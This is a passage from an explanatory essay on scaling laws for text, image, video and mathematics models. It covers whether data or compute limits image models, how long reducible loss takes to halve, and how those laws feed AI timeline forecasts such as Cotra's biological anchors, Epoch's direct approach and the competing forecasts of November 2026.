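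| 16×16 images, pixels | 0.82 | 0.0022 | 2.68 | 0.08% |
| 8×8 images, pixels | 0.57 | 0.0009 | 3.14 | 0.03% |

For a trillion tokens, this amounts to about 11 gigabytes of structure in text and 0.6 gigabytes in 32×32 images.

Text has the lowest data exponent and the most structure, and the two are related. Doubling the dataset removes 18% of the data-dependent part of the loss for text, compared with 39% for video. When the loss falls slowly, the model is still learning from late tokens, which adds to the area between the loss curve and its final value, the quantity used to estimate epiplexity. The same slow fall can therefore make data look inefficient by its exponent and rich in structure by its epiplexity.

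Text's lead over pixels doesn't depend much on the choice of unit. A trillion text tokens contain about four times as many bytes as a trillion colour values, but with equal numbers of bytes, text would still have six to seven times as much structure as 32×32 images.

The advantage of VQ codes is less certain, because it depends partly on counting data in tokens rather than images. A trillion tokens make up 326 million images at 3,072 colour values each, but 3.9 billion images at 256 codes each. For the same 326 million images, the formula gives 3.5 billion nats of structure for 32×32 pixels and 2.4 billion for the coarser codes, the reverse of their order at equal token counts. The finer codes still have more than the pixels, at 5.9 billion.

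Flaws in the 2020 fits also affect the ranking. Finzi and colleagues corrected the fits for embeddings left out of the parameter counts, but the long warm-up may still bias them. The corrected constants imply that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.58 to 0.73 for images and video, compared with 0.46 for text. If the best split between model size and data were even and D₀ stayed the same, the estimate would roughly double for 32×32 pixels and video and rise almost sixfold for 16×16 pixels. Text would still be well ahead, but the order of the other rows would change.

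Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful. A model could learn a lot from chess games that doesn't help it write a letter. They do report one encouraging result. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, a method that favours data whose loss falls rapidly led to higher epiplexity and better results on other tasks. But this is a correlation from one comparison, so it only weakly supports their suggestion that epiplexity explains why training on text transfers so widely.

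### When compute is plentiful and data is fixed

The same formula also covers the case where a developer has far more compute than data. For a dataset of fixed size, Finzi and colleagues show that the best number of training tokens approaches the number in the dataset. Further compute then goes into a larger model, and the learnable structure levels off at the values in the table, a limit that only more data can raise.

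The benefit of more data depends on the exponent β, because the limit grows as D^(1−β). Ten times as much data gives 5.2 times as much structure for text, 4 times as much for 32×32 images, and only 1.9 times as much for video. The video figure is the least certain, since it comes from models that went through 100 hours of footage about 45 times.

This calculation assumes that the model never sees the same example twice, so it doesn't estimate the benefit of repeating data. Other results suggest that this benefit depends on the task and on how many times the data is repeated. The image models of Tian and colleagues followed a power law over hundreds of passes through ImageNet, while the language models of Tan and colleagues overfitted after 100 repetitions of the same mathematics problems.

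### Is data or compute the limit for images?

Yan and colleagues conclude that next-pixel prediction is limited by compute and "far from data bound". This seems to contradict Tong and colleagues, who conclude that images require much more training data than text, and that a trillion-parameter model of both would need more data and compute than developers now use for language.

Needing a lot of data is different from having a shortage of it, and this distinction resolves part of the contradiction. Every training token uses compute, so training that requires many tokens can exhaust the compute budget long before the supply of images runs out. Tong and colleagues compare the requirement with the amount of data in current use, not the amount that exists. They describe high-quality text as nearly exhausted and visual data as endless. Neither they nor Yan and colleagues estimate how many suitable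 images or hours of video exist.

The claims also concern very different scales. Yan and colleagues' projections stop at 10^24 operations. For the other claim, suppose that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion image tokens. With the exponents that Tong and colleagues found for dense models, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 2.6 × 10^15 tokens. Training that model would take 1.5 × 10^28 operations, which is 15,000 times the limit of Yan and colleagues' projections and about 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The figure of 20 billion tokens is an assumption, but no reasonable choice would bring the two budgets close together.

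The next table shows how the amount of data needed grows with compute. It uses 20 tokens per parameter for text, 200 for image diffusion, and Yan and colleagues' projections for completing 64×64 images.

| Compute (operations) | Text tokens | 512×512 images for diffusion | 64×64 images for pixel completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 180 billion | 560 million | 290 million |
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 5.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
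| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 126 billion | No projection |

At 10^24 operations, a developer would need a few billion pictures. DataComp-1B, the web collection that Chickering and colleagues used, has about 1.4 billion, so a shortage at this scale is unlikely. But under the diffusion rule, a developer with the compute of Grok 4 would need about 90 times as many pictures as that collection contains. Developers could then no longer assume there are enough images, especially if they want varied, well-captioned ones.

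Video could fill some of the gap. At one frame per second, the rate at which Tong and colleagues sampled their videos, 126 billion frames correspond to 35 million hours, about 15 times the 2.4 million hours used to train NExT-Vid. But successive frames are too similar to substitute well for separate photographs.

Studies still disagree about how quickly image data should grow with compute. For 64×64 images, Yan and colleagues find that the best number of images for classification grows with compute as C^0.34, while Tong and colleagues find that the best amount of image data grows as C^0.63. A thousandfold increase in compute would require about 10 times as much data in the first case and 78 times as much in the second. The two teams used different tasks, training methods and representations of images, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences. On current evidence, compute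 limits pixel models more than data does, up to about 10^24 operations. For joint models of text and images at the largest scales, whether compute or data is the tighter limit depends on which exponent holds.

### Comparison with a child

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 17,500 hours of visual experience by the age of four. The 2020 video models were trained on about 100 hours of footage, or eight days of the child's waking time. Toto was trained on 100,000 hours, nearly six times the child's four-year total, and NExT-Vid on 2.4 million hours, about 137 times that total. Even so, NExT-Vid misclassifies nearly a fifth of the photographs in ImageNet.

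The child's experience looks even smaller when counted in pictures. At one frame per second, four years contain 63 million frames, about a fifth of the number of photographs in JFT-300M, and many of the child's frames show the same rooms and faces.

The comparison suggests that children learn more from each hour of visual experience than video models do, but it cannot show how much more. A child also hears speech, handles objects and chooses where to look, and a video model trained on recorded footage does none of these. No one has a measure of a child's loss in nats per token, so a scaling curve cannot show how much data a model would need to match a child.

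## What the laws can forecast about capabilities

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but forecasters usually want to know what future AI systems will be able to do. To forecast that from a scaling law, they must estimate how much compute developers will use, what loss a model will reach with it, how well a model with that loss will perform on a task, and what that performance means for useful work. An error in any of these estimates carries over into the ones after it.

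### From compute to ability

Yan and colleagues use an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. This range has little effect on the predicted loss because the scaling exponents are small. With the 2020 exponent for video, 0.14, the reducible loss falls by 62% over five years at fourfold growth and by 68% at fivefold growth. Whether compute for image and video models will grow as fast is a more serious uncertainty, since the estimate describes the largest AI models of any kind.

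Outside text, the link from compute to loss has the best support. Researchers have fitted smooth curves relating the two for images, video, speech and several other kinds of data, and some of these curves correctly predicted the loss of larger models. The curves are reliable for modest extrapolations but much less so for long ones. For the robot world models of Zholus and colleagues, two curves gave matching losses at the largest compute budget, but their estimates of how much of that loss further compute could remove differed by a factor of three.

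The link from loss to task performance is weaker, even for text. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) suggest predicting task performance without using the loss. They found that, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the logarithm of a language model's accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute. This law extrapolated better than earlier methods. For images, the best evidence that task performance can be forecast comes from Yan and colleagues, who successfully predicted ImageNet accuracy at five times their earlier compute. But in the text-to-image models of Fan and colleagues, prompt-following scores stopped rising at the largest size, although the trend from smaller models pointed upwards.

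No scaling law describes how test results translate into real-world ability. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test object detection or segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object). Both usually require images more than 224 pixels wide. A 224×224 image has 12 times as many pixels as the largest images in their study, so a forecast for these tasks would have to extrapolate in resolution as well as compute.

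### How long it takes to halve the reducible loss

Suppose that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that developers always use the best model size. If the reducible loss falls with exponent α, the time it takes to halve is

t = ln 2 / (α × ln 4.5)

The exponents that Henighan and colleagues reported give these times:

| Data | Exponent for compute | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
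| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| Video | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.10 | 4.6 |

The fastest and slowest rows are for the same photographs at different resolutions, and the fastest are too small for practical use, so the table does not rank fields by how fast AI will improve in them. Text would come last by a wide margin, at 9.6 years, but only because its curve has no constant term, so the figure refers to the total loss.

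The value of a halving also varies, because the nats it removes may concern what a picture shows or only its fine texture.

In mathematics, ability can improve much faster than loss falls. The best score on FrontierMath's research-level problems rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Over the same period, 4.5-fold annual growth in compute would have lowered the reducible loss on the 2020 exercises by only 26%.

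### Biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to use growth in compute to forecast when someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Loss curves don't show how much compute that requires, so Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated it using biology.

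One of Cotra's reference points, or anchors, is the amount of computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another is the amount performed by all nervous systems during evolution. Other anchors start from a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it would need. This estimate depends on how long it takes to get useful feedback on a task. When feedback takes longest, a single data point represents several years of experience.

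Epoch AI explains that Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90%, leaving 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low. The report then combined these requirements with projections of spending, computing prices and algorithms. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives the resulting probability of transformative AI by 2036 as about 15%, with a median date of about 2050.

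Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. If transformative AI needed 10 billion times more effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), reaching that level would take 33 years if effective compute doubled every year, 15 years if it grew 4.5-fold a year and 10 years if it grew tenfold.

Scott Alexander discussed the main objections to Cotra's approach in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of her debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that a brain's computation is not a guide to what an artificial system needs, and that unpredictable paradigm changes matter more than gradual improvement in algorithms. He also expected AI to arrive earlier than the report implied. Holden Karnofsky defended the method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* as the best available way to make a best guess, but argued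 that it was better at setting bounds on the date than at pinpointing it.

By 2026, Cotra's median forecast of 2050 looked much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with recognising the importance of scale and anticipating the AI boom, but no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible. One problem was that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute is needed, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

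The two criticisms concern different parts of the forecast. The projected growth rates have already turned out too low, but researchers cannot check the compute requirement against what happened until someone builds a system that everyone agrees is transformative. The objection that brains are the wrong reference therefore remains a reason to distrust the anchors, but the early arrival of powerful AI does not by itself show which anchor was wrong.

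### Epoch AI's direct approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) bases its forecast on the loss instead of the biological anchors. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the direct approach, estimates how much compute a model needs before a trained expert can no longer tell its output from a person's. Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example that if nobody can tell whether an AI or an expert programmer produced a software repository, the AI can program. Passing this test is enough to show ability, but it isn't required, because a program can be excellent without looking like a person's work.

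The calculation treats the expert as a judge who reads a text one token at a time and weighs two hypotheses, that a person wrote it or that a model did. If a person wrote it, each token gives an ideal judge, on average, evidence equal to the KL divergence between human text and the model. The reducible loss estimates this quantity. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence. The number of tokens required is therefore about

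k = 4.6 / reducible loss

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the reducible loss doubles the time a judge needs to tell a model's output from a person's. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett says a model has k-performance if a trained judge cannot distinguish its output from a person's over a length of k.

The published Chinchilla formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.23 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need only about 20 tokens. A real expert cannot calculate the exact probability of every word and would need more. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore include a model of how well people tell texts apart, and their result depends heavily on this model.

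The next table shows what the same formula implies for a text of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, if model size and data grow at the same rate. The figures are illustrative, not estimates by Barnett and Besiroglu.

| Judge | Reducible loss needed (nats per token) | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.00046 | 6 × 10^41 | 10^15 |
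| Needs 10 times as much text | 0.0046 | 10^35 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Needs 100 times as much text | 0.046 | 2 × 10^28 | about 45 |

Changing the judge's skill by a factor of 100 changes the compute needed by a factor of more than 10^13. The small exponents that make the loss easy to predict from compute also make it hard to predict the compute needed, because a small change in the required loss means a huge change in compute.

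Critics also question whether the constant in the formula is the entropy of human text. If it is not, a model's loss could reach the constant while its text remained distinguishable from a person's. This problem most affects the top row of the table, which depends on a gap of less than a thousandth of a nat, far smaller than the uncertainty in the constant.

Another objection is that the test requires the wrong skill. People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, yet they can write scientific papers. Barnett accepts that a model can be superhuman and still be easy to distinguish from a person. He replies that the method gives an upper bound on the difficulty of training and doesn't describe how developers will train such a model. This answers the objection, but the bound is too loose to narrow down a date much.

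Images show how loose this test is. By the 2020 fit for 32×32 photographs, reducing the evidence an ideal judge could find in a single picture to 4.6 nats would take about 6 × 10^19 petaflop-days, or ten trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4. Yet image generators already make pictures that people mistake for photographs, because people ignore faint irregularities in the exact pixel values that an ideal judge would notice. The test also matters little for mathematics, because a correct proof is valuable whether or not it looks like a person wrote it.

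### Forecasts in the scaling papers

The scaling papers contain narrower forecasts that are easier to judge.

| Forecast | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy and completion quality of pixel models at 3.5 × 10^20 operations | Yan and colleagues | Correct when tested |
| The best model size grows as about C^0.7 for every kind of data | Henighan and colleagues | Too high for text, and probably for pixels |
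| A model predicts the last frame of a clip almost perfectly with 10^4 petaflop-days | Henighan and colleagues | Affordable, but untested |
| A text-to-image model uses 20% of a caption's information at 3 trillion parameters | Henighan and colleagues | Untested |
| Pixel models reach about 85% accuracy on ImageNet at 10^24 operations | Yan and colleagues | Affordable, but untested |

The successful forecast extended a trend only fivefold, with the same kind of model, data and test. The failed forecast relied on a biased measurement, which more careful extrapolation would not have corrected. Its points lay close to the fitted line, so a close fit is not enough reason to trust a forecast.

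The three untested forecasts matter much less in practice now that many developers generate images and video by diffusion and several joint models receive images through pretrained encoders. Such a model with 3 trillion parameters would not test the 2020 forecast for captions, which assumed that the model predicts one colour value at a time. Henighan and colleagues did conjecture that other architectures would show similar trends with size, even if they performed better overall. Wu and colleagues found that the benefit of pictures for predicting the accompanying text grows steadily with compute, which is consistent with this conjecture, but they measured a different quantity.

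Nobody knows whether the accuracy trend for pixel models continues to 10^24 operations. Yan and colleagues warn that models with many billions of parameters could scale differently, and that the long sequences at higher resolutions could change the training dynamics. Since cheaper methods already match the projected accuracy, developers have little reason to pay for a training run that large.

### What the curves leave out

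Henighan and colleagues suggested that scaling laws shift attention away from the details of architectures and training methods, and that many capabilities might emerge continuously as scale increases. Since then, changes in method have been among the main reasons forecasts based on a fixed curve went wrong.

The simplest way to include better algorithms is to treat them as extra compute. If a new method makes each operation e times as effective, the curve becomes

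L = L∞ + (C₀ / (eC))^α

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms double its effectiveness each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. The time to halve the reducible loss then falls from 4.6 to 3.2 years for 32×32 images and from 2.7 to 1.9 years for mathematics. This calculation holds only if new methods leave the scaling law's exponent and constant unchanged. For images, changing the tokeniser changes both, and in reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues found that changes in method could raise the performance ceiling.

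Falling prices are one measure of how much a fixed curve can miss. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, achieving 75% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 725 times less.

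Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of reaching a given score falls 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at about 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

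These figures measure the price of running a model, which also reflects cheaper hardware, smaller models and competition, so they cannot be used as e in the formula. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented on the article that investors subsidise AI companies' losses, which may make the fall in price look steeper than the technology alone would justify. Another commenter argued that the cost of completed, open-ended work probably falls much more slowly, since it includes failed attempts and human checking. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they do not measure how quickly image or video models are improving.

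The curves also leave out transfer between kinds of data. A modern system may learn about the world mainly from text and then apply that knowledge to images. A forecaster could not use an image-only curve to predict gains like those that researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford got from adding text.

For mathematics, the largest omission from the scaling laws is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. With this method, progress depends on the supply of problems with checkable answers as well as on compute. Work on text-to-image models has partial equivalents, such as checking whether a picture contains the right number of objects. It is much harder to write a program that judges whether a video is emotionally moving or a design is elegant. Methods that produced rapid progress in mathematics may therefore help with some image and video tasks more than others.

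### The dispute over forecasts in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, two groups published opposing views of how far progress on checkable tasks will carry over to other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative. But they argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, and so miss the open-ended work where AI is weakest.

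Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence comes from CRUX, an evaluation project that gives AI agents long, messy assignments. Frontier agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. The team plans to repeat the evaluations with newer models.

They also expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs, not as proof that AI will have little effect. If they are right, we could forecast task performance perfectly and still predict poorly when the benefits will arrive.

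In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect much faster change. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that would lead a company to rely on it alone rather than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

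Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then extrapolate several trends:

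| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts from a model's training loss. The group's earlier model used effective compute, but linked it to ability through the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), the group acknowledged that nobody knows what task length would correspond to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length would. It therefore added estimates based on programmers' productivity gains and AI companies' revenue.

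The November forecast is a large revision. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by that month at under 4%, even in its most aggressive model-based forecast. The surprise is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt the model that the group then adjusted to fit it. The several methods also don't independently confirm the forecast, because some of them rely on the same METR estimate or on staff members' reports of their own productivity.

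Both groups could be right about the present, because AI can speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments, whose results are often easy to check, and still be unable to produce a good paper alone. The groups disagree about whether AI will soon gain the remaining skills. The straight-line method assumes that research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, will keep improving at its recent rate. Kapoor and colleagues believe that open-ended skills of this kind are lagging. A model's average loss on text, images or mathematics exercises does not measure research taste.
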